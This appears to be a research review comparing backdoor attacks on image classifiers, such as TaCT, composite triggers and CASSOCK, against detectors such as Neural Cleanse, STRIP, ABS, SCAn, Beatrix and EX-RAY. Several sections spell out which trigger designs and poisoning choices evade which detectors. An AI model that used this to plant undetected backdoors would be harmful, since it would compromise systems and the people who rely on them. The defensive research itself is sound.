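A backdoor can also activate by accident when someone other than the intended person wears the trigger. One test in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) used sunglasses as a trigger that was meant to make a face recogniser misidentify only one person. The trigger worked on 97.5% of that person's pictures, but the recogniser also labelled 13.9% of other wearers' pictures as the target. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) uses a mismatch between a picture and the accompanying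 text as the trigger, so a user who mistakes one object for another can set it off. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that requiring two or three trigger words instead of one cut the activation rate on ordinary requests to language-model agents from about 1% to 0.2–0.3%.

### Attacks without digital editing

The same property that causes accidents also makes the attack easier to carry out. As Wenger and colleagues point out, a digital trigger requires someone to alter the image after the camera takes it and before the model processes it, which rules out attacks in real time. A composite trigger requires only that the right things be in view. A sticker also needs no digital editing, but unlike an umbrella, it looks out of place to anyone who examines the picture.

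Zhao and colleagues tested this with nine phone videos. In six, a person held an umbrella correctly throughout while the lighting, distance and angle changed. The attack's average success rate was between 98.8% and 99.7%, depending on the detector and the type of attack. They attribute this to the trigger's geometry, because the umbrella stays above the person even when the light changes its colour. In TaCT, by comparison, success fell to 76% when the trigger's position varied.

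In the other three videos, the umbrella moved in and out of position. Average success was still between 95.4% and 98.0%, and the backdoor fired on 0.5% to 3.9% of the frames that broke the rule. One detector had a false trigger rate of 11% on one video. Most errors came from frames in which the umbrella was just outside the required position. The attacker therefore has to keep the umbrella well within that position, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using a larger one.

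## Tests of detectors that assume a universal trigger

Tang et al. and Lin et al. tested whether their restricted triggers escape five detectors published in 2018 and 2019. Neural Cleanse and ABS examine the trained model, Activation Clustering examines the training data, and STRIP and SentiNet check each input as it reaches the model.

### How the TaCT tests worked

Most of the TaCT tests used German traffic signs. Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks with a TaCT backdoor, one for each combination of 43 target classes and 32 triggers (four patterns in various positions). For comparison, they trained another 1,376 with an ordinary backdoor. They also trained 320 networks of each kind on CIFAR-10. STRIP and SentiNet check individual images, so the team tested them on 4,000 images, half of which carried the trigger.

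A detector can catch every backdoor by flagging everything. The researchers therefore set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of backdoor cases, then measured its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flagged. Random guessing at that setting would also flag 95% of harmless cases, so a false positive rate near 95% is no better than chance.

| Detector | Signs, ordinary backdoor | Signs, TaCT | CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
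|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| ABS | not tested | not tested | not reported | 64.3% |

Tang and colleagues stood to benefit from these results, because the same paper presents their own detector, SCAn, as the remedy. But they took some care to be fair. They ran the original code for Neural Cleanse and STRIP and the released program for ABS, and they gave STRIP and SentiNet help that a real defender wouldn't have. The columns for ordinary backdoors also show that four of the detectors worked in their tests when the trigger was universal.

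However, most of these detectors were not designed to catch source-specific triggers. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, limit their claims mainly to triggers that work on any input. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, target attacks that can be reused on different images. Wang and colleagues tre restricted triggers as a separate case. The tests therefore measure how these detectors perform when their assumptions don't hold.

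### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse relies on a universal trigger being a shortcut. In a clean model, it takes a large change to make pictures of every other class look like a stop sign. If the model has a backdoor whose target is the stop sign, a small sticker is enough. For each label in turn, the program searches for the smallest pattern that sends images of all other classes to that label. It then checks whether one label's pattern is much smaller than the rest:

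anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median size)

Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose a model has five labels and their patterns have sizes of 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110. The median size is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. The pattern of size 20 is 80 below the median, so its index is 80/(1.4826 × 10), or about 5.4, and Neural Cleanse flags its label.

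A TaCT trigger causes images of only one class to be misclassified as the target label and doesn't affect the other 41 classes, so it isn't the kind of pattern the detector searches for. The search must find a different pattern that works on every class, and this pattern is about as large for the target label as for any other label.

With the threshold at 2, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target label in only 89 of the 1,376 models, a recall of 6.5%. It also flagged 3,096 labels that were not the target, so its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was only 2.8%. Picking labels at random would give a precision of 2.3%, since one label in 43 is the target. Neural Cleanse raised more than two flags per model on average, so an owner who rejected every flagged model might well have rejected many backdoored ones, but mostly because of flags on the wrong labels.

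In a smaller experiment, Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on five models whose triggers worked on different shares of all images. The larger the share, the smaller the pattern Neural Cleanse found. At a share of 50%, the pattern for the target label was smaller than about three quarters of the patterns for clean labels. They call this an outlier, but about a quarter of the clean labels would meet the same standard. The trend still fits their explanation. It also suggests that cover samples help an attacker avoid detection, because a trigger planted without them spread to more than half of all signs, above the 50% share at which Tang and colleagues call the pattern an outlier.

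A defender could run a separate search for every pair of source and target class, but this takes roughly N² searches for N classes, or 1,806 for the traffic signs instead of 43. According to Tang and colleagues, the Neural Cleanse paper proposes a divide-and-conquer scheme that needs only on the order of N log₂ N searches. They argue that this scheme fails against TaCT because Neural Cleanse rarely finds the trigger when it searches over many classes together, so the defender still has to search every pair.

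### STRIP and SentiNet

These two detectors wait for a suspicious input and test whether the trigger keeps its effect when the rest of the picture changes.

STRIP blends many copies of the input, each with a different clean image, and measures how much the model's answers vary. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a digit classifier whose backdoor turns any digit with a small square in the corner into a 7. The answers vary when they blend a clean 8 with other digits, but the model answers 7 every time if the 8 carries the square.

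STRIP measures the variation by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives each class. Entropy is zero if the model gives one class a probability of 1, and about 3.3 bits if it gives ten classes equal probability. STRIP flags inputs with low entropy. In the original tests, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs at a threshold that rejected 1% of clean ones.

A TaCT backdoor activates only when the trigger appears with features of the source class. Blending the image with one of another sign leaves the trigger visible but mixes the source-class features with the other sign's, so the network's predictions vary much as they do for a clean image.

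On CIFAR-10, STRIP's false positive rate was 21.6% at a 95% detection rate, far better than on the signs. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes. STRIP draws its clean images at random, and the backdoor is most likely to survive a blend with another image of the source class. If the classes are equally common, about 10% of blends use such an image with ten classes, but only 2–3% do with 43. But even on CIFAR-10, raising the detection rate to 99% increased the false positive rate to 71.8%.

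To give STRIP its best chance, Tang and colleagues then blended inputs only with images of the source class. The false positive rate fell to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 but was still 54.2% on the signs. Their explanation is that blending two images destroys some of the features that identify the class, even when both show the same kind of sign, and the backdoor depends on those features. Clean inputs probably also look more suspicious in this version, because each is blended with only one other class and the model's predictions can vary less. A real defender wouldn't know the source class and would have to try all 43.

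SentiNet finds the region of a picture that mattered most to the model's decision, pastes it onto clean pictures, and counts how many the model now gets wrong. A large region could cause errors just by covering the object, so SentiNet also pastes a patch of noise in the same place and records how confident the model is. It flags the region if pasting it changes most of the model's answers but pasting noise there leaves the model confident.

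Tang and colleagues gave SentiNet the exact trigger pattern instead of having it find the trigger, but its false positive rate on the signs was still 82.6%. Pasting a TaCT trigger onto a picture of another class in effect makes a new cover sample, which the network usually labels correctly, so only pictures of the source class reveal the trigger's effect.

However, SentiNet did slightly worse with ten classes than with 43, which casts some doubt on the explanation of STRIP's results. If only the larger share of source-class images mattered, SentiNet should also have improved on CIFAR-10. The trigger may also have spread further beyond its source class on CIFAR-10, as Yang and colleagues found for some triggers, but this would presumably have helped SentiNet too. STRIP's better result on CIFAR-10 may depend more on how the two networks respond to blended images.

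Li and colleagues point out that Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SentiNet also rely on the trigger being the same in every image. A sample-specific trigger breaks that assumption and still works on nearly any image, so an attacker who only wants to get past these three detectors may not need to restrict the trigger to certain inputs.

### Activation Clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) presents a method for a defender who has the training data. The defender trains the network, sorts the images by label, and records each image's activations in the last hidden layer. For each label, the defender then reduces the activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each point in the group with the nearest centre.

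K-means returns two groups whether or not the data is poisoned, so the defender also needs to measure how well the groups separate. Tang and colleagues used the silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to the others in their own group and far from those in the other group. A high score suggests that one group is genuine and the other contains attack images.

This procedure requires only that attack images and genuine images of the target class have different representations, so the trigger need not work on every input. According to the original paper, the representations should differ because the network responds to the source class's features and the trigger in attack images, but to the target class's features in genuine ones. By that reasoning, TaCT should be no harder to detect than an ordinary backdoor, since its attack images must keep their source features.

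On the traffic signs, Activation Clustering's false positive rate rose from 0% to 77.5%. This test used ten dimensions, so it is better evidence that the groups mix than the two-dimensional plots were. On CIFAR-10 the rate was only 21.1%, so the groups must have stayed separate more often there. Tang and colleagues wrote their own version of Activation Clustering from its description, so it may differ from the original. They report that a related method, Spectral Signatures, also fails, but give no figures.

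Later work found that representations can be hard to separate for reasons unrelated to source classes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean images don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found label-specific and universal triggers in models trained without poison, and tested Activation Clustering on both kinds. For each kind, sets of clean images and sets that included triggered images had overlapping silhouette scores, and many clean sets scored higher. This is a harder case than the one the method was built for, because the models were not trained on the triggers, but restricting the trigger made no visible difference.

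### ABS

*ABS* (artificial brain stimulation), by Liu, Lee and colleagues, looks for single neurons that can force a label. The program feeds clean images to the network, varies one neuron's activation while holding the others in its layer fixed, and measures how each label's score responds. A neuron is suspect if some level of activation sharply raises one label's score whatever the image shows.

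ABS then builds a candidate trigger for each of the most suspicious neurons and stamps it on clean images. The released code classifies the model as backdoored if a trigger sends more than 88% of the stamped images to one label.

ABS thus requires a trigger that works on most inputs and a backdoor confined to one or a few neurons. Tang and colleagues argue that TaCT violates both conditions, because several neurons may respond to the trigger and their response also depends on the features of the source class. On 320 TaCT models and 320 clean ones, ABS had a false positive rate of 64.3%, rising to 97.1% when it had to detect 99% of the backdoors. They state that ABS did about as well as SCAn on ordinary backdoors but don't report the numbers, so the table has no baseline for ABS.

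They also tried two defences that repair a model instead of inspecting it. One lowered TaCT's average success rate from 76% to 74%, and the other from 98% to 92%.

### The composite attack against the two scanners

Lin and colleagues tested their composite attack against only Neural Cleanse and ABS. Neural Cleanse starts from random values, so they averaged its results over ten runs. The average anomaly index was 1.26 for the backdoored CIFAR-10 model and 1.37 for a clean one. For traffic signs, it was 1.60 with the backdoor and 1.57 without. All four values are below the detection threshold of 2.

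On the face recogniser, which has 1,283 labels, the Neural Cleanse scan hadn't finished after four days. Lin and colleagues report the same timeout for the clean model, so the number of labels caused it, and the timeout isn't evidence that the composite trigger evades the search. ABS ran only on CIFAR-10, where it missed the backdoor. The paper therefore has results from only two of its seven tasks for Neural Cleanse, and one for ABS, to support its claim that neither scanner could detect any of its backdoors.

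Composite triggers appear to escape Neural Cleanse for a different reason than TaCT does. Neural Cleanse assumes that a real trigger is unusually small. A composite trigger may work on nearly any input, but a pattern that activates it has to contain recognisable features of two classes, such as an airplane and a car, so it is unlikely to be much smaller than the pattern that makes the model assign pictures to an uninfected class.

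Lin and colleagues tracked the size of the smallest pattern during the search. With an ordinary patch backdoor, the pattern quickly became very small, but with the composite backdoor it stayed close to the clean model's size throughout. They saw the same in ten other models. ABS has a similar problem, because the network already has neurons for airplanes and cars. A patch trigger raised the highest activations in the network far more than the composite trigger did.

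### Later tests with ordinary triggers

In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested Neural Cleanse and ABS on the case both were built for, a small patch that works on any image, and found that both often failed. They had no part in either attack, although one of them had co-written the STRIP paper.

Neural Cleanse can't work on a task with two labels. The median of the two trigger sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and the anomaly index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67.

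Neural Cleanse also did badly on deep networks. Qiu and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored model for each of four architectures with 19 to 152 layers, on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Neural Cleanse judged both models correctly only for the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. In two of the other seven cases it called both models backdoored, and in five it called both clean. Each case had only one pair of models, so the exact count means little, but the gap between clean and backdoored models tended to shrink as the networks got deeper. The patterns Neural Cleanse found in deeper networks looked more like the target class than like the real trigger.

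The traffic-sign network in the TaCT tests has only eight layers, and Neural Cleanse worked on it when the trigger was universal, so its failure there can reasonably be attributed to TaCT. On a 100-layer network, an attacker might evade Neural Cleanse with an ordinary patch.

Whether ABS detects a backdoor depends on how much of the training data the attacker poisons. When Qiu and colleagues poisoned 11% or 1.5% of the data, the backdoor worked on over 99% of stamped images, but ABS gave the models scores close to those of clean ones. They suggest that poisoning less of the data spreads the backdoor over many neurons, while poisoning 50% concentrates it in a few. An attacker who controls training can also spread it deliberately. When Qiu and colleagues kept every weight within 0.01 of its value in a clean model, ABS missed the backdoor even with half the data poisoned.

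This makes the ABS results for restricted triggers harder to interpret. The attack images in the TaCT tests made up about 2% of the CIFAR-10 data, so ABS might have missed an ordinary trigger too, and there is no published baseline to check this against. The composite attack used 9%, which is also below the level at which Qiu and colleagues saw ABS fail. But ABS detected the backdoor in a control network that Lin and colleagues trained with the same number of poisonous samples and no mixed samples, so a low share of poison can't by itself explain why ABS missed the composite trigger.

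## Tests of detectors built for restricted triggers

Tang and colleagues' detector, SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), doesn't need the trigger to work on every input. Like Activation Clustering, it looks for two groups of images under one label, but it measures the distance between them differently.

### How SCAn works

SCAn treats the latent representation r of an image as the sum of two parts:

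r = μ + ε

The identity μ is the same for every image in a class, while the variation ε differs from image to image. In face recognition, μ represents the person, and ε represents pose, lighting and expression. Tang and colleagues assume that ε follows the same distribution in every class, since people smile and turn their heads in much the same ways. The defender can therefore estimate that distribution from all the classes together.

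A clean class has one identity. The target class of a backdoor has two, μ₁ for the genuine images and μ₂ for the attack images, although the network gives both the same label. SCAn tests for this in five steps:

1. run clean images of all classes through the network and estimate S, the covariance matrix of ε, which records how much representations normally vary in each direction;
2. take all the images under one label and fit a single group with centre μ;
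3. split the same images into two groups at random, compute the centre of each group, move every image to the group that fits it better, and repeat until the groups stop changing;
4. calculate how much better two groups fit than one;
5. do this for every label, and flag any label whose score is far above the median.

The fourth step is a likelihood-ratio test. If μⱼ is the centre of the group that an image ends up in, the score for a label is

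J = Σ [ (r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μⱼ) ]

The first term measures how far each image is from the centre of the whole class, and the second measures how far it is from the centre of its own group. Two groups fit a little better than one even in a clean class, so SCAn compares each label's score with the scores of other labels. It uses much the same outlier formula as Neural Cleanse, but with a threshold of about 7.4 instead of 2.

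SCAn's main advantage over Activation Clustering is the matrix S⁻¹. Suppose a representation has only two coordinates, and genuine images of a sign have a standard deviation of 10 in the first (because of lighting, say) and 1 in the second. If attack images differ from genuine ones by 5 in the second coordinate, Activation Clustering's k-means step will probably miss them. It uses plain distance, so it splits the images along the first coordinate, where they are most spread out, and attack images end up in both groups. SCAn divides each difference by the usual spread, so the shift of 5 counts as five standard deviations.

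Tang and colleagues ran SCAn on the same kinds of TaCT models that defeated the older detectors. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the infected classes, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes on the traffic-sign data and none on CIFAR-10. Each traffic-sign model has 43 classes, so if the errors are spread evenly, about 6% of clean traffic-sign models would have at least one flagged class.

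### What SCAn needs from the defender

SCAn needs clean images to estimate S, but it still worked when they made up only 0.3% of the dataset, which would be about 120 pictures for the traffic signs. It also worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned.

A harder requirement is that SCAn has to see the attack images. Ma and colleagues show why in a critique of the method. If a class contains n₁ genuine images and n₂ attack images, and d is the distance between their centres in units of the usual spread, the score comes to

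J = n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) · d²

For a class with 1,000 genuine images, the factor in front of d² is 9.9 with ten attack images and 47.6 with fifty. For the same distance between the two groups, the score is therefore almost five times higher with fifty.

SCAn also did well when checking inputs one at a time as they reached the model, with a false positive rate of 0.32% on the signs, but Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more. Ma and colleagues point out that an intruder could get past an authentication system dozens of times before then. A crooked administrator who wants to pass as the CEO may need to get past it only once. SCAn was also slow in Ma and colleagues' tests, taking 13.6 seconds per image, compared with 0.04 seconds for STRIP.

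A company that trains its own model can avoid this delay by running SCAn on the training data, which already contains the attack images. A customer who buys a finished model usually can't, because the supplier has no reason to hand over the poisoned data. SCAn therefore protects much better against someone who poisons data than against a dishonest supplier.

An attacker can also plant several backdoors with different target classes. SCAn compares each class's score with the median, so if many classes have high scores, none of them stands out. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss infected classes at eight triggers. With 18%, it could handle 21 target classes among the 43 signs. No amount of clean data helps once most classes are targets, but by then the backdoors have started to interfere with each other. On ImageNet, targeting more than half of the classes lowered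 clean accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

Tang and colleagues also tried to defeat SCAn themselves, with a program that repeatedly adjusted the trigger, retrained the network and checked the score. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two graphics processors, the score had not fallen meaningfully. But the program changed only the trigger's pattern. It always put the same trigger on the attack images and the cover samples, and a later attack succeeded by changing this.

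### Beatrix

SCAn assumes that variation follows a normal distribution and that attack images have the same variation as genuine ones. Ma and colleagues tested the first assumption on a model with a sample-specific backdoor and found that it failed for about 60% of the features. Their detector, Beatrix, makes neither assumption.

Beatrix uses the activations of an intermediate layer, before the network has reduced the picture to a single vector. Such a layer has many channels, each of which responds to some feature at every position in the image. If v is the table of activations, with one row per channel and one column per position, its Gram matrix is

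G = v vᵀ

Each entry multiplies two channels' activations at each position and adds up the results, so it is large when both features appear in the same places. For example, if two channels have activations (0, 3) and (0, 2) across two positions, the entry is 6. If the second channel's activations are (2, 0) instead, the entry is 0. Each channel's average is the same in both cases, so a detector that used only averages could not distinguish them. Beatrix also raises the activations to higher powers before multiplying them, which gives more weight to the strongest responses.

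For each class, the defender computes these matrices for some clean images (Ma and colleagues used 30) and records each entry's median and typical distance from that median. Beatrix then measures how far a new image's entries fall outside a wide band around these medians, and flags the image if the average excess is larger than for nearly all clean images. To decide whether a class is infected, it runs a second test that compares the flagged images with the rest without assuming a particular distribution.

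Ma and colleagues mainly wanted to detect sample-specific triggers. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100% for a perfect detector. On traffic signs, SCAn's F1 score for finding infected classes fell from 96.2% with universal triggers to 36.9% with sample-specific ones, while Beatrix's fell from 96.8% to 91.1%.

Beatrix also works against the composite attack. It identified bird as the infected class and detected 92.1% of the pictures that combined an airplane and a car, at a false positive rate of 5%. That would be good for a one-off search through suspicious pictures, but less useful for a system in constant use. If one input in 1,000 contained the trigger, only about 2% of the flagged images would be real attacks.

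Ma and colleagues describe source-specific triggers and criticise SCAn, the detector designed to catch them, but didn't test Beatrix on them. Beatrix may well detect them, since a TaCT attack image has to keep features of its source class, and these could produce combinations that are rare in the target class. But SCAn fails on sample-specific triggers, which shows that a detector that works on one kind of restricted or variable trigger may not work on another.

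Ma and colleagues also trained models to make the Gram matrices of triggered images resemble those of clean images, an attack that requires control over training. On CIFAR-10, a moderate version lowered Beatrix's detection rate to 51.7% at a false positive rate of 1%, while the backdoor still worked 94.6% of the time and clean accuracy was 89.8%. A stronger version reduced detection to 14.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 69.5%, which most buyers would notice.

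### Natural triggers in clean models

A buyer who has only the finished model and no triggered images can't use either method before deploying it. The buyer can instead search for the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, but separately for each pair of source and target classes. *CASSOCK*, the 2022 paper about a stronger source-specific attack, tested this search on ordinary source-specific backdoors. It caught 41% of them on CIFAR-10 and 46% on traffic signs, even though the defender knew what kind of backdoor to look for. *CASSOCK* doesn't report how many clean models the search would flag.

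That omission matters because small patterns that turn one class into another also exist in clean models. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a clean ImageNet model that anyone could download. A 25×25-pixel patch in the corner of the picture made the model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. The two birds are similar, and the patch, which appears to show a junco's eye and beak, contains some of the features that distinguish them.

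Natural triggers cause many false alarms. Liu and colleagues encountered them in TrojAI, a competition in which IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, asks teams to pick out the backdoored models from a large mixed set. In the second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers hard to tell from planted ones. False alarms increase as the search allows larger triggers. When they set ABS to search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

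EX-RAY is an extra step that runs after ABS or another search program has found a candidate trigger. It checks whether the trigger consists of the features that normally distinguish the two classes. Let g be the part of the network up to some late layer and h the rest, and let a be an image of the source class and b an image of the target class. EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of features M whose values can be swapped between the two images to swap their labels:

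h( (1 − M) · g(a) + M · g(b) ) = target class

h( (1 − M) · g(b) + M · g(a) ) = source class

It computes one such set for genuine images of the two classes, and a second for source images with and without the candidate trigger. If the sets largely overlap, the trigger is probably natural. The junco patch would pass as natural because it adds the features that distinguish a junco from a hummingbird. A purple polygon that makes a model classify one traffic sign as another would not, because neither sign is purple.

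The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can change the label either by adding features of the target class or by hiding features of the source class. A set that only turns source images into target images may miss triggers that hide source features.

In the second TrojAI round, ABS on its own flagged 254 of the 276 models with polygon triggers and 218 of the 552 clean ones. With EX-RAY added, 198 backdoored models and 19 clean ones were still flagged. Across all the datasets, EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms and lost up to 30% of the real detections. The tests' definition of a backdoor includes source-specific ones, since it only requires the trigger to turn one class into another. But Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for source-specific and universal triggers, so we can't tell from these figures whether EX-RAY works equally well against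 both.

### Detecting composite triggers by search

Liu and colleagues tested the composite attack separately. They trained five CIFAR-10 models with Lin and colleagues' code, mixed them with 20 clean ones, and used ABS to search for trigger patterns of up to 600 pixels, more than half of the picture. ABS flagged all 25 models. EX-RAY still flagged all five backdoored models but cleared 16 of the 20 clean ones. One of the backdoored models had been trained to label pictures of an airplane with a car as birds, and the pattern reconstructed from it had wheels. EX-RAY classified the pattern as planted because wheels have little to do with birds.

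ABS missed the composite trigger in the original tests partly because it searched for small triggers. A search that allows larger triggers finds it, but it is then hard to avoid flagging clean models too. Four false alarms in 20 clean models is still a lot, and with so few models the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

Lin and colleagues had suggested a simpler test for their attack, in which the defender mixes images from different classes and counts the model's predictions. If the model keeps classifying mixtures of airplanes and cars as birds, something is probably wrong, since a clean model would more often choose one of the two classes shown. The defender doesn't have to reconstruct a trigger, but does have to try the right combination of classes. Ten classes make only 45 pairs, whereas the 1,283 people in Lin and colleagues' face recogniser make 822,403. Testing every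 pair might still miss a trigger that needs three people. The defender's way of mixing images also has to preserve the features that the backdoor relies on.

### CASSOCK

TaCT uses the same trigger on attack images and cover samples, so the network is trained to respond to one pattern in conflicting ways. *CASSOCK* reduces this conflict with two changes that an attacker can use separately or together.

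The first change makes the trigger faint on the attack images used in training and fully opaque on the cover samples. The network learns to react to even a weak trigger on the source class and to ignore even a strong one on other classes. At test time, the attacker uses the opaque trigger, which is stronger than any trigger in the source-class training images.

The second change is to build the trigger from features of the target class. If the target class is horses, the attacker takes ten pictures that a network confidently labels as horses, uses optimisation to find the regions that most influence the label, and pastes those regions onto the attack images and cover samples. An attack image then contains real horse features, so its representation should lie close to those of genuine horses.

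*CASSOCK* compares these attacks with an ordinary source-specific attack as a baseline. Each cell gives the result for CIFAR-10 first and for traffic signs second:

| Attack | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Detected by SCAn | Detected by class-pair search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, same trigger throughout | 92.8% / 93.4% | 13.7% / 15.1% | 64% / 61% | 41% / 46% |
| Faint trigger on attack images | 95.3% / 95.9% | 1.5% / 2.3% | 35% / 31% | 22% / 25% |
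| Trigger made of target features | 93.5% / 94.6% | 2.7% / 3.5% | 3% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Both changes | 96.3% / 96.2% | 1.7% / 1.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

All three attacks had lower false trigger rates than the baseline and also higher success rates. An attacker therefore doesn't have to give up success rate to lower the false trigger rate, at least compared with this baseline. However, the baseline is rather weak. Its false trigger rate on traffic signs is about three times as high as the one Tang and colleagues achieved.

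The improvement was largest in a test with faces. The source class was one man, George Robertson, the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, and the target was Colin Powell. When the attacker tuned both attacks so that nobody else in sunglasses was mistaken for Powell, the baseline worked on only 48.7% of Robertson's pictures, compared with 86.1% for the version with the faint trigger. Of the tests in these papers, this one is closest to the administrator's problem. It suggests that confining a fixed trigger completely can make the attack much less successful, and that most of this loss is avoidable.

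*CASSOCK* also reports that a larger network, ResNet50, gave slightly higher success rates and lower false trigger rates on CIFAR-10 than the eight-layer network in the main tests. This fits the idea that a source-specific trigger works better when the network is better at recognising the source class. With more source classes, the trigger took effect more often on inputs from classes outside the chosen ones.

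The detection rates for the baseline are hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' results. SCAn caught 95% of infected classes in their tests with almost no false alarms, but only 64% and 61% in *CASSOCK*. One likely reason is that *CASSOCK* used fewer attack images. It poisoned 5% of the source class, or 250 images on CIFAR-10, whereas Tang and colleagues used 1,000. By Ma and colleagues' formula, this difference alone would reduce the target class's score by a factor of about three and a half. If so, an attacker can weaken SCAn considerably by using fewer attack images, provided the backdoor still works. *CASSOCK* also gives no false positive rates, so SCAn's threshold may have been stricter there.

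SCAn failed almost completely against triggers made of target features, but those attacks may require more control than an attacker would have where SCAn is meant to be used. It is meant for a company that trains its own model on data that someone may have poisoned. *CASSOCK* says that an attacker in this situation can't interfere with training, but the attacks that SCAn missed add a term to the training loss, and they were less successful and less well confined without it. Only the version with the faint trigger clearly needs only poisoned data, and SCAn still caught about a third of those cases. However, in the paper's formula, the extra term only gives more weight to errors on the source class, the target class and the attack images. Someone who can only poison data might achieve something similar by adding duplicates of these images.

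A third defence in the same tests, Februus, removes the part of an input that most influenced the model's decision and fills the gap with plausible background. On CIFAR-10, it restored the correct label for 60.8% of triggered images from the baseline attack, but only 5.7% when the attacker made both changes.

EX-RAY would probably have trouble with these triggers too, although *CASSOCK* didn't test it. Liu and colleagues describe a backdoored model that EX-RAY wrongly cleared because the planted trigger, a red polygon, happened to overlap with the main difference between the two classes, a red border. A trigger made from target features would produce this overlap every time, because it consists of the features that EX-RAY treats as a sign of a natural trigger.

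### Later attacks and current evaluations

*LOTUS* (2024) restricts the trigger further by dividing the images of the source class into several parts and giving each part its own trigger. Each trigger works on only some of the source-class images, so a search for one pattern that works on all of them has the same problem that Neural Cleanse had with TaCT.

Class subspace orthogonalization (Yang et al., 2025) addresses the same problem as EX-RAY. It suppresses a class's normal features while searching for a trigger, so that natural differences between classes affect the result less. Triggers made from target features are presumably the hardest case for this method too, because suppressing the class's own features would also suppress part of the trigger.

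Many evaluations of new defences leave out source-specific attacks. The tests of Beatrix covered many triggers, including warping and reflection, but no source-specific ones. The results of the *SoK* review also leave out TaCT. A defence can therefore have many good results without having been tested against a trigger that works only on inputs from a single class.

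## Experiments that separate the restriction from the evasion

TaCT's trigger works on fewer inputs than an ordinary backdoor's, and its cover samples train the network not to choose a label from the trigger alone. Either difference could explain why the older detectors missed it. If the reason is that the trigger works on fewer inputs, an attacker has to choose between a trigger that works on every input and one that stays hidden. If the reason is the cover samples, a single trigger may be able to do both.

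Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) built attacks that use cover samples but are meant to work on images of any class. They describe them in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, the later version of *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*. The attacker can only poison data. The defender has the training set, deletes the images that a filter such as Activation Clustering or SCAn flags, and retrains the model.

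### Cover samples from every class

In TaCT, the attack images come from the source class and the cover samples from a few other classes. Qi and colleagues instead stamp images picked at random from all classes. They give a random subset the target label, and these become the attack images. The rest (half or two thirds, depending on the attack) keep their correct labels and become cover samples. Because there is no source class, the network can't fit the data with a simple rule such as "trigger plus stop sign". It has to use the trigger together with whatever distinguishes the stamped images from one another.

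This also weakens the backdoor, because the training data now contain many stamped images that don't belong to the target class. To compensate, the attacker puts weaker versions of the trigger on the training images and uses the full trigger only in the attack. The full trigger is stronger than the trigger on any cover sample. *CASSOCK* used a similar trick, but weakened the trigger only on the attack images.

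Qi and colleagues made two versions of their attack, one with small patches and one with a faint picture laid over the whole image. They tested both mainly on CIFAR-10, with 150 attack images (0.3% of the data). The most effective filter in their tests was SPECTRE, a 2021 method that gives each class a score for suspicious structure and deletes images only from the class with the highest score. They set it to delete 1.5 times as many images as there were attack images, but a real defender wouldn't know how many attack images there were.

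Three of their attacks used the same set of patches and the same number of attack images:

| Attack | Meant to work on | Cover samples | Attack success rate | Attack images that SPECTRE removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches only | Any class | None | 100.0% | 94.7% |
| Patches with TaCT's labelling | One source class | 300, from several classes | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Patches with the new labelling | Any class | 300, from all classes | 97.5% | 0% |

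Restricting the trigger to one class did not protect the attack from SPECTRE, even with 300 cover samples. Taking the cover samples from all classes protected it completely and lowered its success rate by 2.5 points, while the trigger still worked on any class. Using less poison did not help TaCT. With only 50 attack images, SPECTRE removed all of them from ordinary TaCT and 90% from the version with the weaker patches, compared with 6% from the new patch attack.

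However, the attacks in the last two rows differ in more than which inputs their triggers work on. TaCT's attack images all show the same kind of object, which may make them easier to find as a group, and its cover samples come from fewer classes. A source-specific attack with cover samples from every other class, like the one Yang and colleagues tested in 2025, would be a closer match.

### Why TaCT separated again

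Tang and colleagues' plots showed TaCT's attack images mixed with genuine images of the target class. But when Qi and colleagues trained on TaCT data with standard data augmentation, which randomly shifts and mirrors the training images, the two groups were visibly separate again.

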